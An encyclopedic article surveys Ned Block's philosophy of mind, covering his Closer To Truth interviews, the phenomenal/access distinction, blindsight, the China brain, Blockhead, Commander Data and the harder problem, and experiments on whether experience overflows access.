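# Ned Block on Closer To Truth: phenomenal consciousness, access consciousness and machines

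## Kuhn's interviews with Block and the two kinds of consciousness

Ned Block is an American philosopher of mind at New York University, best known for distinguishing two meanings of "consciousness". Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, or what it is like to be in a state such as seeing red or feeling pain. Access consciousness is the availability of a state's content for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. The two nearly always occur together in ordinary life, as when a driver sees a red light and brakes, but Block argues that they are different. He also doubts that a system has experience merely because it processes information in the right way. If he is right, a computer could reason and converse as people do without experiencing anything.

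Block moved to New York in 1996 from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he had chaired the philosophy program, according to Closer To Truth's *Ned Block* profile. Closer To Truth is a nonprofit and a television series that runs on public stations in the United States. Its host, Robert Lawrence Kuhn, has a doctorate in brain research and interviews philosophers and scientists about the cosmos, life, the mind and religion. Block has appeared there at least six times:

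- An interview on the mind-body problem belongs to the episode "What is the Mind-Body Problem?". Closer To Truth prints a full transcript and no date.
- An interview on the soul belongs to "Can a Person Be a Soul?". Closer To Truth again gives a transcript without a date.
- An interview on whether consciousness is an illusion has a filming date of 23 April 2010, which Block (2012) gave when he posted the video on the website of the publisher Frontiers. The technology think tank IEET reposted it in August 2013 as Block (2013), in *On Consciousness as an Illusion*, with a note that he explains why consciousness is not one. Neither site offers a transcript, so his reasons there have to stay unreported.
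- Closer To Truth's *Ned Block*, a video for the episode "What's the Stuff of Mind and Brain?", has neither a date nor a transcript.
- Closer To Truth's *Five Questions with Ned Block* (2024) is a short written exchange of 2 February 2024. Block remarks in it that large language models involve no scientific breakthrough but that their successes "are informative about cognition". He does not mention consciousness in that answer.
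- A long conversation about perception, cognition and his book *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* carries the title Closer To Truth's *Ned Block on Perception, Cognition, and Consciousness*. The podcast feed of Closer To Truth dates it to 10 July 2024.

### Water and adding machines

Kuhn began the interview on the mind-body problem by asking what the problem is. Block answered that it is the question of the mind's fundamental nature, and that things can have different sorts of nature. Water turned out to have a chemical nature, a certain structure of hydrogen and oxygen. An adding machine is defined by its function, which is already part of the concept, so there was nothing comparable to discover.

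Block then applied the same distinction to the mind. "Consciousness is like water," he told Kuhn, meaning that its essence is biological and that science has to discover it. He compared thought and the rest of cognition to adding, because he considered them probably mainly functional, a matter of how representations work to produce thinking. When Kuhn asked whether researchers could pursue the two problems separately, Block said they should work on them together, because answers that did not fit each other would have to be wrong.

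Functionalism is the view that the whole mind is like adding, in that what makes something a given mental state is what it does, meaning its causes, its effects and its relations to other states. Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out certain computations is enough for consciousness, whatever carries them out. The philosopher John Searle, who rejects it, explained its appeal to Kuhn in another interview for Closer To Truth. One program can run on many kinds of machine, which philosophers call multiple realizability, so on this view the hardware does not matter and the right program would create a mind. Block accepts something close to functionalism for thought but denies it for experience. He stated this position to Kuhn through the comparison with water but did not argue for it. His arguments are in papers he published from 1978 on.

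The identity theory fits the comparison best. Block traced it for Kuhn to the psychologist U. T. Place and the Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart in the 1950s. They held that consciousness is a process in the brain, in the same strict sense of "is" as in "two plus two is four." They modeled this claim on scientific discoveries, such as that heat is the motion of molecules and that fire is oxidation.

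Kuhn suggested that an identity of this kind would be a complete answer. Block agreed, but said that if people are told that what it is like to see red is a certain property of the brain, they will want to know how that could be, even if it is true. This is the explanatory gap, our inability to see why a given brain state goes with one experience rather than another or none. Block added that we do not even see how we could come to understand this. He borrowed an illustration from his colleague Thomas Nagel. A Greek philosopher before Socrates could not have understood the claim that matter is energy, because he lacked concepts of matter and energy that would let him see how both refer to the same thing. We may be in the same position with experience and the brain.

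Block thinks the work has two parts. Neuroscientists have to find better concepts of the brain, and philosophers and scientists have to improve the concepts of consciousness. Kuhn proposed that nearly all the work is in neuroscience and that the rest will follow from it. Block had some sympathy with that, but he still wanted distinctions on the mental side and expected scientific findings to require some revision of our ordinary concepts.

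Kuhn's last challenge was that consciousness may be unlike anything else in science and perhaps impossible to explain. Block replied that a present lack of understanding is not an obstacle in principle. A hundred years ago, he said, people could not understand how life could be biological, but later they did, and he is optimistic that the same will happen with consciousness. The comparison is a reason for patience, but it is imperfect for someone with Block's views, because explaining life largely meant explaining what organisms do, such as growing and reproducing, and Block denies that experience is a matter of what a system does.

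He put the point about identity differently in an interview with Neil Manson for *The Philosophers' Magazine*. He said that identities in general have no explanation. Nobody can explain why Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens, only why the two names refer to the same man. Consciousness is the one case where asking "why?" seems to make sense, because the way an experience presents itself to us is the experience. Block thinks this creates the illusion that consciousness can't be explained. In his view, the gap is in our understanding and gives us no reason to think that experience is something beyond the brain.

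### The soul

Block rejects functionalism about experience but not physicalism, the view that everything, consciousness included, is physical. In the interview on the soul, Kuhn asked him about the old answer that a person needs some immaterial substance. Block called it "the explanation of despair". People who find nothing material that explains what makes a person a person try something immaterial, and "soul" is then just a name for what they do not understand.

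Kuhn countered that billions of people have believed in an immaterial self and found the belief enlivening, and that for them, reducing everything to a brain is the despairing view. Block conceded that the explanatory gap can comfort a dualist, someone who thinks mind and matter are distinct. But he pointed out that people once thought mould grew out of nothing and that only a miracle could explain how living things reproduce. Both now have physical explanations, which he said gives "at least some degree of hope" that consciousness, the remaining mystery, will get one too.

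He also mentioned out-of-body experiences, which researchers can now produce by stimulating the brain. This evidence is weaker than it may look, because it shows only that such an experience depends on the brain, which many dualists would grant. Block's wording allows for the difference between dependence and identity. He said that the experience is identical to a brain process, or at least that the brain process subserves it.

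Kuhn asked Block what he would want to know if someone proved that an immaterial substance exists. Block imagined a bush that burns without being consumed, which everyone examines and nobody can ever explain. He would ask whether the phenomenon follows laws or a higher being's whim, and how it acts on physical things. It might turn out to be an undiscovered part of nature. Block does not rule out the supernatural, but he thinks there is currently no reason to believe in it.

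### What the 1995 paper separates

In the mind-body interview, Block asked only that people separate phenomenal consciousness from "certain other kinds", and he did not tell Kuhn what these were. He drew the distinction in full in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (Block, 1995). It appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints articles with other researchers' commentaries and the author's response.

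Block admits that he cannot define phenomenal consciousness without circularity. Instead, he offers near-synonyms, such as "experience" and Nagel's phrase about what it is like to be in a state. He also gives examples, including seeing, hearing, tasting, being in pain, and the way thoughts and emotions feel. More controversially, he claims that these experiential properties are distinct from any cognitive or functional property.

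Block also uses the explanatory gap to point to phenomenal consciousness. Francis Crick and Christof Koch had proposed that neurons oscillating in step at 35 to 75 hertz are central to consciousness. Such oscillations might explain how the brain ties the redness of a square to its shape and motion. They do not explain why seeing red is like anything, or why a brain with the same oscillations could not have a different experience or none. Block leaves open whether such a brain is possible, but if it is not, he wants to know why.

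Block defines a state as access conscious if, because one is in it, a representation of its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. The speech condition is dispensable, since Block wants to allow that chimpanzees have such states. *Some Concepts of Consciousness*, a later, abridged version of the paper, replaces "poised" with "broadcast". Block made the change because being poised is only a readiness, whereas an experience is happening now, and he wanted the functional notion to match experience as closely as a functional notion can.

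The inverted spectrum, a traditional thought experiment, illustrates what "phenomenal" is meant to refer to. Two people both call tomatoes red and grass green, stop at the same traffic lights and sort paint samples into the same piles, but when one looks at a tomato, she has the kind of colour experience that the other has when looking at grass. They have the same information about colour and use it in the same way, so the difference between them is phenomenal. Block told Manson that what represents red in him might be what represents green in someone else, much as a colouring book could use any numeral for red. A functionalist can answer that two people whose states had all the same causes and effects would have the same experiences, so a complete inversion is impossible. Block deliberately left this dispute out of the 1995 paper, whose main argument does not need the inverted spectrum.

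Block separates the two concepts because he considers consciousness a mongrel concept, one that combines quite different ideas and so leads to mistakes. He compares it to the term, roughly "degree of heat", that a group of seventeenth-century investigators in Florence used for both temperature and heat. When they tested whether a source could melt paraffin, source A came out hotter than source B, but when they measured how much ice each source melted in a given time, B came out hotter than A. The results seemed paradoxical as long as the investigators used one term for both quantities. "Consciousness" also covers self-consciousness and the monitoring of one's own thoughts, but Block thinks access is the notion people most easily and most dangerously confuse with experience.

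In the abridged version, Block also says that if phenomenal and access consciousness are the same thing, the computational approach to the mind is right, and what a mind is made of should not matter. If the biology of experience is crucial, he says, we can expect the two kinds of consciousness to diverge somewhere.

Block gives an everyday example of phenomenal consciousness without access consciousness. Someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been digging up the street outside for some time. Block says the person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. The example depends on introspection, which he regards as a starting point for understanding experience but not as conclusive. He admitted to Manson that in a similar case, where someone notices a refrigerator's hum only when it stops, the change in sound might itself produce the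 impression of having heard the hum before.

### Blindsight and the mistaken inference

The confusion in the paper's title concerns blindsight. Patients with damage to the primary visual cortex often have blind areas in their field of view. If an experimenter flashes a line in such an area and asks what was there, the patient says "nothing". But some patients are reliably right when asked to guess whether the line was vertical or horizontal. They can also shape a hand correctly to grasp an object they say they cannot see.

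Blindsight patients do not act on information from the blind area unprompted. The psychologist Anthony Marcel observed that a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water there, though Block notes that real patients probably could not make out a glass in that area at all. Several theorists concluded that consciousness must have the function of making information available for reasoning and action, because the patient is not conscious of the glass and also fails to use the information about it.

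Block objects that the patient lacks both the experience of the glass and access to the information that it is there. The missing access is enough to explain why the patient fails to reach for the glass, since information can't guide deliberate action if it never gets to the systems that control such action. Concluding that experience has the job of guiding action attributes an obvious function of access to experience. This mistake is easy to miss because the word "consciousness" is used for both.

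Block leaves open whether experience has a function. The patient may lack access because experience is missing, which would be a "bold hypothesis, not a fallacy". Block sketches three arrangements that someone who kept the two concepts apart could test, though blindsight alone does not show which is correct. Experience might be the gateway through which information passes to the brain's executive system. It might be identical to that system. Or it might come after the executive system and do nothing to control action.

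Block imagines a patient with "superblindsight" to show that access without experience at least makes sense. This patient has learned to guess without prompting. The knowledge that there is an X in his blind area pops into his mind, as some people just know what time it is, and he can reason and act on it. He reports that there is something it is like to see an X in the good part of his visual field, but nothing it is like to know about the X in the blind part. If he is right, his visual system is in a state that is access conscious but not phenomenally conscious.

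No such patient seems to exist, and several promising leads that Block followed up failed. He treats this as evidence that experience and access are closely tied in fact, even if the concepts differ. He later mentioned one potential case to Manson, a man who was missing most of his primary visual cortex. The man said "It clicks" and insisted that he had no visual sensations, though he could read words and recognise faces.

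The same mistake appears in arguments about epilepsy. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield described patients who walked or drove home during a seizure while "totally unconscious", and Searle inferred that consciousness makes behaviour flexible and creative. But Searle wrote elsewhere that a totally unconscious driver would crash. Block thinks Searle switches concepts, because the driver who gets home is supposed to lack experience, while the driver who would crash lacks access. Penfield mostly describes failures in planning and decision, which give little reason to think that these patients felt or saw nothing.

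Block also jokes about the whole practice of inferring a thing's function from what happens when it is lost. Martians want to learn what a drinking fountain in the Pentagon is for, so they vaporise it. Pipes burst, everyone runs out to look, and the Martians conclude that the fountain's function was to keep people in their offices.

### Dennett's objection

In a commentary on the paper, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that Block had mistaken differences of degree for differences of kind. Dennett held that mental contents differ only in how rich they are and how much they influence the rest of the mind. Ordinary sight ranks high on both and blindsight very low, but in his view blindsight isn't missing a further ingredient called experience.

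Dennett imagined giving the superblindsight patient much more information. Suppose the patient can say at once that the blind area contains a bright orange X in Times Roman italic, about two inches high, on a blue-green background with a smudge on it. Dennett doubted that anyone would believe this person had no visual experience. He also thought that if someone could report only that the sighted part of the visual field held an X and not an O, a claim to have rich experience there would be baffling. Dennett also complained that Block had taken the blindsight patients' word for their lack of experience. A report is the best sign of access, so Block was using evidence about access to settle a question about experience that he held to be separate.

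Block replied that experience can carry very little information. With their eyes closed, people can distinguish only a few levels of light and dark, as can many people who are legally blind, yet this is plainly experience. Orgasm, his other example, also conveys little information, and no one doubts that it feels like something. A good deal of information can also be present without experience. One blindsight patient, known as DB, had sharper vision in parts of his blind area than in his sighted area under some conditions. A few people who cannot recognise faces respond faster to Prince Charles's name after seeing Princess Diana's face, while insisting that they have no idea whose face it is. Block granted that very rich pictorial information may always come with experience in human beings, but as an empirical fact rather than by definition.

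A functionalist can appeal to the quality of access instead of its richness, and say that the superblindsight patient lacks experience only because his access is second-rate. Block responds with an example from peripheral vision. If you wave a coloured object near your ear, you can see it move but can hardly make out its colour or shape. Your access to the object is also middling, yet you experience its movement.

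These replies seriously weaken the idea that experience is simply a large amount of information. They are less effective against the idea that experience is access of the right kind, because people can report and act on both the glimmer behind closed eyelids and the movement at the edge of vision. Superblindsight would count against that idea, but it is imaginary, and the drill example relies on memory and introspection. In 1995, Block thought the evidence for experience without access was the more promising, but needed further investigation.

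## 1978 to 2003: arguments against functionalism and the harder problem

The arguments that Block left out of his conversations with Kuhn begin with *Troubles with Functionalism* (Block, 1978). He still cited it in a 2024 book review for *Science* when he wrote that he opposes computational functionalism. In the paper, Block first explains what it would mean to define a mental state by what it does. Suppose psychology consisted of three rules: skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. A functional definition of pain replaces the mental words with letters. Being in pain then means being in a state A such that skin damage causes A, A causes "ouch" and another state B, and B causes a wrinkled brow. Anyone could build a simple machine with artificial skin, a brow and a recorded "ouch" that has states A and B but no pain. Functionalists can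 accept this, because they think the right theory would be far richer and whatever fitted it would feel pain.

Such a theory could take the form of a machine table, which lists an output and a next state for every combination of input and current state. Block's example is a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. A dime buys a Coke straight away. A nickel puts the machine into a different state, in which another nickel buys the Coke. The table doesn't specify what the machine is made of. On the simplest version of functionalism, each of a person's mental states is a state in a similar but vastly longer table.

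### The people of China

Block then imagines a human body with a radio link in place of a brain. The people of China, which he chose because it had a billion inhabitants, each get a two-way radio and one rule from the table that describes you. Satellites display a letter for the current state of the whole system. One citizen's entire job might be to wait until the letter is G and input 17 arrives, then send output 191 to the body and change the letter to M. For an hour, the body responds to everything as you would, and the system has the same functional organisation as you, although no citizen needs to know what the whole system is doing.

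If your experience of red is one of the states in the table, the Chinese system enters that state too, and functionalism implies that the system experiences red. Block's argument depends on the premise that it doesn't. He claims only a "prima facie doubt" that there is anything it is like to be the system, and he admits that intuitions about such cases are notoriously fallible. He therefore adds the principle that we should not accept a doctrine with an absurd consequence if nothing else supports the consequence, nothing explains the absurdity away, and there is no good reason to believe the doctrine. He argues that functionalism is such a doctrine.

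If the system has no experience, the right functional organisation is not enough for experience. This is compatible with physicalism, because the system differs physically from a brain. It is also compatible with a functional account of thought. Adam Pautz and Daniel Stoljar write in their *Introduction* to a 2019 volume on Block's work that he holds the Chinese system would be intelligent and have beliefs and desires. The thought experiment does not identify what the system lacks, so it can't show that a silicon system would lack the same thing.

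Some functionalists object that the system would be far too slow to hold a conversation or play bridge. Block answers that we might meet intelligent beings so slow that they look almost inanimate until we speed up films of them, and who have to slow down films of us. A harder objection is that a brain seems no more likely to have experiences than a crowd does. Block grants that a "hunk of quivering gray stuff" is not an intuitive candidate, but he replies that we have both brains and experiences, so we know that brains can support experiences. We have no similar knowledge about crowds. He also argues that pain is not the best explanation of the system's screams, since its designers built it to mimic ours.

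Block considers what he would say if X-rays showed that trained fleas were carrying out the rules in his own head. He compares this question to asking an atheist what he would say if he turned out to be God, because it assumes what Block doubts.

According to *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987), the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland claimed that a system as complex as a mind would need at least 10^30,000,000 people, far more than the billion Block imagined. A hundred million inputs, each either on or off, can occur in about 10^30,000,000 combinations, and a machine table needs a separate rule for each. Nobody can picture that many people, so an intuition about a billion people with radios may be a poor guide to a system that would match a person. Block can reply that he needs only a possible system, but the Churchlands' point still weakens the intuition he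 started from.

Hilary Putnam, who had proposed that pain is a functional state, tried to exclude such cases by stipulating that a creature that feels pain cannot be made of parts that themselves have the functional organisation for pain. Block responded with a story about tiny people who fly spaceships that behave exactly like electrons and protons. If you lived among them and ate food made of these ships, your body would eventually be made of them too. Block sees no reason why you would feel any less pain, because your neurons would work as before. He suggests that our doubts about the Chinese system come partly from the reasonable view that our mental states depend on our actual psychology and neurophysiology.

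Ian Phillips (2020), in a review of *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, asks why neurophysiology should be the level that counts. Block looks below psychology because no psychology we can currently conceive of explains experience, but the same is true of neurophysiology. We know that we have brains as well as experiences, but we also know that we process information. Phillips thinks this favours psychofunctionalism, which defines mental states by the causal roles that scientific psychology, rather than common sense, identifies. The Chinese thought experiment is much less effective against that view, since a crowd that matched us in all those roles would be far more like us than one that only behaved like us.

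### Replacing neurons one by one

In 1996 the philosopher David Chalmers gave functionalists a positive argument, known as the Fading Qualia Argument ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience). Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, considers it perhaps the strongest argument for the view that a conscious system need not consist of any particular material. In the argument's thought experiment, Dave is watching a loud, colourful basketball game. Someone replaces his neurons one by one with silicon chips that do exactly the same job, until no biological material remains and Dave has become Robot. The functional organisation never changes, and neither does anything that Dave says or does. If Robot has no experience, Dave's experience must have disappeared at some point during the replacement.

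Consciousness might vanish all at once when a single chip goes in. Chalmers rejects this because it would require an arbitrary break in the laws of nature, unlike any we know. Or it might fade, so that halfway along, a man called Joe would see tepid pink where Dave saw bright red, and hear a distant rumble in place of the roaring crowd. But Joe functions exactly as Dave does, so he would still say that the colours were vivid, and in the functional sense he would believe it. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that a rational being with no functional fault could be so wrong about his own experience. He concludes that Robot would be conscious. If the replacements were people with radios who each did the work of one neuron, the same reasoning implies that a version of the Chinese system would be conscious too.

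Block thinks such a large error is possible. In a 2019 reply to the philosopher Michael Tye, which Phillips quotes, he points to people who are paralysed on one side of the body and systematically deny it, a condition called anosognosia. He considers it a "useful corrective" to the idea that experience and beliefs about experience can't differ on a massive scale. The comparison helps, but these patients have brain damage that disturbs how they function, and Joe by hypothesis has no such damage.

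Block addressed this difference in 2023, suggesting, as Mogensen reports, that Joe does suffer from a pathology because the processes by which he introspects on his experience are misfiring completely. Chalmers had ruled this out because Joe functions just as well as Dave. Block objects that this begs the question, since someone who doubts that function determines experience need not agree that it determines what counts as a fault. The objection is fair, but it implies that nothing in Joe's thought or behaviour could ever reveal his error.

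Mogensen grants that the argument has a weakness, though he would not be surprised if someone repaired it, and he offers a different response. Suppose an experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain. Replacing neurons makes it less and less clear whether the pattern is still brain activity, without turning it into a dimmer pattern. It would then be indeterminate whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, but certain that he has no other. Experience would neither fade nor stop at a sharp point. But anyone who accepts this response has to accept that a creature can be neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious.

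### Blockhead

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that copies only a person's conversation, whereas the Chinese system copies a person's internal organisation. Block used the machine to argue against a definition of intelligence inspired by the mathematician Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He improved the definition so that it no longer depended on how easily the judge is fooled, and defined intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

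The machine works by looking up stored replies. Programmers list every conversation that people could type within an hour and in which one party always makes sense. English has a finite number of words, so the list is finite. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The philosopher Frank Jackson later named the machine Blockhead.

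Block concludes that his machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun. A machine that could learn and solve problems would have intelligence of its own, not just display its makers'. Block compares his machine to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves on to the other, so the player's brilliant moves are no evidence that he is brilliant.

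Blockhead would be too large to build. Suppose the judge knows only 1,000 words and types exactly 20 of them in each turn. That allows 1,000^20, or 10^60, possible remarks per turn, and (10^60)^10, or 10^600, sequences over ten turns. Even with one stored reply for each sequence, the machine would need about 10^600 entries, and the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. The count includes gibberish, which makes up most of the remarks, because the machine needs a sensible response to that too.

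Block replies that the machine only has to be possible in principle. He is attacking a definition of intelligence, which fails if something could meet it without being intelligent, whether or not anyone can build that thing. The argument works against the definition, but good conversation may still be evidence of intelligence, because in our universe anything that talks sensibly for an hour on any subject must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

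Block's 1981 argument was about intelligence, but he later broadened its conclusion to include consciousness. Pautz and Stoljar write that, under the influence of the philosopher Stephen White, he used the example against any theory on which two beings with the same dispositions to behave must be the same psychologically. Most functionalists can accept this result because they also care about internal states, and Blockhead's are nothing like ours. Block himself thinks intelligence requires the right computations, which the Chinese system performs and Blockhead does not.

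### Commander Data

In 1978, Block doubted that a system could have experience just because it functioned like a person. In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, Block (2002) asked how we could find out whether such a system did. He published a longer version of the paper in 2003. His example is Commander Data, an android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* whose legal status goes on trial when a scientist wants to take him apart. In Block's version, Data matches us in all the causal relations among inputs, mental states and behaviour that common sense recognises, such as pain causing moans. But his internal mechanisms are fundamentally different from ours, and might be silicon chips.

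Block makes three background assumptions. Experience is real, and no definition in terms of function captures it. Unless we learn otherwise, we should suppose that experience has a physical nature, and that when two beings have similar experiences, the similarity has a physical nature too. And scepticism is off the table, so humans and bats are conscious, while rocks and laptops are not. He then argues from four premises:

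1. We have no reason to believe that everything that could function like us in ordinary terms shares some deep physical property. For all we know, then, a being like Data is possible.
2. Functioning like us is a reason to think that a being is conscious, but we could discover something that cancels this reason. Suppose a being's counterpart of pain turned out to be the process that regulates the pituitary gland in us, which we never feel. The being would still function as we do, but we would have much less reason to think that it felt pain. Block stipulates that Data has no mechanisms of this revealing kind.
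3. A fundamentally different physical make-up is not, by itself, a sufficient ground for believing that a being lacks consciousness.
4. We have no conception of what would be a sufficient ground for believing that Data is conscious, or that he isn't. By a sufficient ground, Block means one strong enough for knowledge, though not for certainty.

Anyone who met Data would reasonably feel sure that he was conscious. We usually infer like causes from like effects, and other people who behave as we do also have brains like ours. Learning that Data has no such brain removes the support for this inference. Block compares two computers that perform the same computations, one with electricity and the other with fluid in pipes. The fluid helps cause what the hydraulic computer does, but we can't conclude that the electronic one contains fluid. Likewise, something other than experience might do in Data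 what experience does in us.

Block admits that he has no real argument for the last premise and hopes that readers will find it obvious, but he explains why evidence is so hard to imagine. The science of consciousness has to start from humans and animals with similar brains. Suppose it discovers that human experience depends on certain oscillations, which Data lacks. To know whether the oscillations are essential to consciousness or only to the human form of it, we would already need to know whether Data is conscious. Psychological laws raise the same difficulty. In humans, perceived brightness is proportional to light intensity raised to a fixed power. If Data's responses did not follow this law, we could not tell whether he lacked experience or had a different mechanism for it. Even connecting your brain to his and seeing through his eyes would not settle the question, because your brain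 might be supplying the experience.

Physicalists could still count Data as conscious by identifying experience with a disjunction, "our mechanism or his", or with the common-sense functional organisation that he shares with us. Block thinks we could have no good reason to accept either view, though he does not think that either is false. Scientists accept that water is H2O because this explains a great deal, including why ice floats. "Our mechanism or his" explains nothing comparable. When molten glass hardens without forming a crystal lattice, we don't invent a disjunctive property so that we can call it freezing. The functional view has a similar weakness. If pain turned out to raise the pitch at which people hear sounds, the functional roles known to common sense would not explain why.

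So the only physicalist theories we could have reason to accept leave Data without experience, yet we have no evidence that he lacks it. Block calls this discomfort the harder problem. He doesn't claim it is permanent, and he leaves open whether to live with it or weaken one of the assumptions.

Chalmers's hard problem is to close the explanatory gap between brain processes and experience. Someone could face it without ever thinking about other people, whereas the harder problem is about what we could know of beings unlike us. The harder problem also differs from the ordinary problem of other minds, in which a sceptic asks how you know that anyone else is conscious. Block assumes that other people are conscious, but this does not help us know whether Data is.

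### McLaughlin's and Hohwy's replies

The philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued in 2001 that Block had misunderstood why we believe in other minds, an objection Block reports in the longer version of his paper. According to McLaughlin, other people's behaviour is evidence that they are physically like us, and this physical likeness is our real ground for thinking them conscious. We have no doubt that a baby or a paralysed person with Alzheimer's disease is conscious, though both function very differently from healthy adults. Yet we would have little reason to think a robot was conscious if it functioned like a baby. McLaughlin therefore held that once we know what Data is made of, we should conclude that he is not conscious.

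Block agrees that physical likeness is a substantial part of our reason for thinking others are conscious, but not all of it. When two beings behave alike, the common cause might be experience itself, even if its physical basis differs between them. He adds that behaviour can reveal more about inner structure than McLaughlin allows. In the nineteenth century, long before anyone knew the physiology, scientists began to work out how colour vision is organised from facts like this one: nothing looks both red and green. If Data passes every behavioural test for seeing colours as we do, his machinery probably shares some abstract structure with ours. McLaughlin's examples are good evidence that physical likeness can justify confidence that a being is conscious without much functional likeness. But they don't show that physical difference is evidence that consciousness is absent, which his argument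 about Data requires.

McLaughlin returned to the subject in the 2019 volume, where, according to Phillips, he argued that we could attribute consciousness to Data, as we do to ourselves, only if consciousness consisted in common-sense functional organisation, and that it does not. His reasons were that a crowd like the Chinese system would have this organisation without experience, and that patients who wake under anaesthesia but can't move have experience without much of the usual function. Block answered that a paralysed patient's brain would play its normal role if it were part of a normal body, so functionalists can accommodate such cases. Phillips finds the argument indecisive for this reason, and because he doubts the intuition that the crowd would lack experience.

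Block told McLaughlin that we have no conception of how to find out that a system like the crowd is conscious. Yet in his reply to Tye in the same volume, he wrote that the crowd has no experience because it lacks the necessary biological mechanisms. Phillips notes this ambivalence. By the standard of the harder problem, Block does not know that the crowd lacks experience, so his denial has to count as a theoretical bet on biology.

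The philosopher Jakob Hohwy challenged the claim that we can't conceive of any evidence that would settle the question. In *Evidence, Explanation, and Experience* (2004), he argued that inference to the best explanation can lead to discoveries about beings unlike us, and that Block assumes otherwise without showing it. Scientists can usually extend a theory to an unfamiliar case without settling that case first. If a theory explained human consciousness well enough, we might reasonably apply it to Data. Block's point about laws partly answers Hohwy, since Data would share only some of the laws of human experience, and we would have to know which ones mattered. Hohwy's approach would work best if one theory of human consciousness explained much more than its rivals. If several did equally well and disagreed about Data, Block's problem would remain.

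## 2007 to 2024: experiments on experience without access

Before scientists can extend a theory of human consciousness to a being like Data, they have to settle whether human experience includes access. In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007), Block used a patient known as G.K. to explain why this is hard. Because of a brain injury, G.K. can't identify an object on his left when there is another on his right. In brain scans, the area that responds to faces was almost as active when he denied seeing a face on the left as when he reported one. He may have experienced the face without knowing it, or the lack of access may have prevented the experience, and he would deny seeing a face in either case.

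Researchers look for the neural basis of experience in people who can report what they experience, so whatever they find may include the neural basis of access too. They therefore can't use those findings to discover whether experience ever occurs without access. Block calls this the methodological puzzle.

To resolve this puzzle, Block looks for the theory that best explains all the evidence, not only the reports. He compares the puzzle to measurement error, which we can study only by making more measurements. If astronomers get varying figures for the moon's diameter, they can still model the errors in each method and possible changes in the moon itself, then test both models.

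He also argued for less than he had in 1995, when he claimed that some experiences are inaccessible. In 2007 he claimed only that the machinery of access is not part of experience itself. Experience might still causally require access, just as bananas need air and light to grow but do not contain them. His main evidence came from experiments on very brief visual memory.

### Sperling's letters

People who glimpse a group of letters tend to insist that they saw more than they can report. Sperling (1960) devised a test of this claim in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*. He showed five trained subjects each card for a twentieth of a second. The largest cards had three rows of four letters and digits, and when subjects wrote down everything they could, they got 4.3 of the 12 symbols right on average.

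Sperling then asked for only one row. A high, middle or low tone, sounded just after the card disappeared, told subjects which row to write down. They could not know the row in advance, so their score on it was a fair sample of what they could have reported from any row, much as a few exam questions sample what a student knows. They got about three of the four symbols right. Multiplying by the number of rows gives the estimate:

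symbols available ≈ 3.03 per row × 3 rows ≈ 9.1 of 12

This is more than twice what they could report from the whole card. Individual subjects averaged between 8.1 and 11.0 symbols. The extra information faded quickly. When the tone came a second late, accuracy dropped to 38 per cent, or about 4.6 symbols, close to the ordinary limit.

### Rectangles that change

*Large capacity storage of integrated objects before change blindness* (Landman and colleagues, 2003) combined Sperling's method with a test of how well people notice changes. As Block describes it, subjects looked at eight rectangles for half a second, then at a blank screen, then at eight rectangles again. A line pointed to one of them, and subjects judged whether its orientation had changed.

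When the line appeared with the second set of rectangles, subjects could keep track of about four, after a correction for guessing. When it appeared with the first set, they could keep track of nearly all eight. In the crucial condition, the line appeared during the blank interval, and subjects kept track of six or seven rectangles, even a second and a half after the first set had gone. Landman and colleagues concluded that people briefly store a large representation, which the second display overwrites.

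In another experiment, researchers sometimes pointed to the wrong rectangle before the right one. The subjects did no worse, so attending to one rectangle had not erased the others. Subjects also did well when either the size or the orientation might change. Block takes this as a sign that they stored something like an image, from which they could recover either feature.

Sligte, Scholte and Lamme (2008) used displays of up to 32 items and identified an intermediate store, which they called fragile visual short-term memory. It outlasts the afterimage and holds more than working memory, the small store people use for reasoning and reporting. With eight items, it held about seven after one second and five after four seconds, while working memory stayed at four. A late flash of light did not disturb it, but an overlapping pattern did, which suggests it depends on the brain's visual areas rather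 than the retina.

### From available to experienced

Sperling measured the information "available" to his subjects. His results show that the brain briefly holds most of the letters and that people can use any row of them, but not that people experience all of them. The retina also holds far more than four items, and nobody thinks that retinal activity is experience.

Block (2011), in *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access*, therefore also relies on subjects' reports that they saw all or almost all of the letters. He accepts these reports unless there is evidence against them. He estimates that subjects experience about 10.5 letters well enough to tell them apart, based on 3.5 in each of three rows, a higher figure than Sperling's average. Only three or four letters can enter working memory. Block concludes that experience has greater capacity than access, a claim known as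 overflow.

In overflow, most letters must go unaccessed, but the right tone would have made any one of them accessible. Block compares this to a lottery, in which any ticket could win but not all of them can.

The argument also depends on access having a small capacity. Block borrows his account of access from global workspace theory, which holds that a content is conscious when it is broadcast to many cognitive systems at once. He identifies the workspace with working memory, whose limit of about four items appears in very different experiments. In one, rhesus monkeys watch people put apple slices into two buckets. The monkeys reliably choose four slices over three, but choose at random between three and eight because eight is too many to keep track of.

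The "mesh" in the title of the 2007 paper is the fit between this psychology and the brain. If experience depends mainly on visual areas at the back of the brain, and access depends on a workspace that includes frontal areas, we should expect their capacities to differ. In a later experiment that Block cites, a magnetic pulse to part of the prefrontal cortex impaired working memory but left fragile memory intact. This is good evidence for two memory systems, but a critic can accept that both exist and still deny that people experience everything in the larger one.

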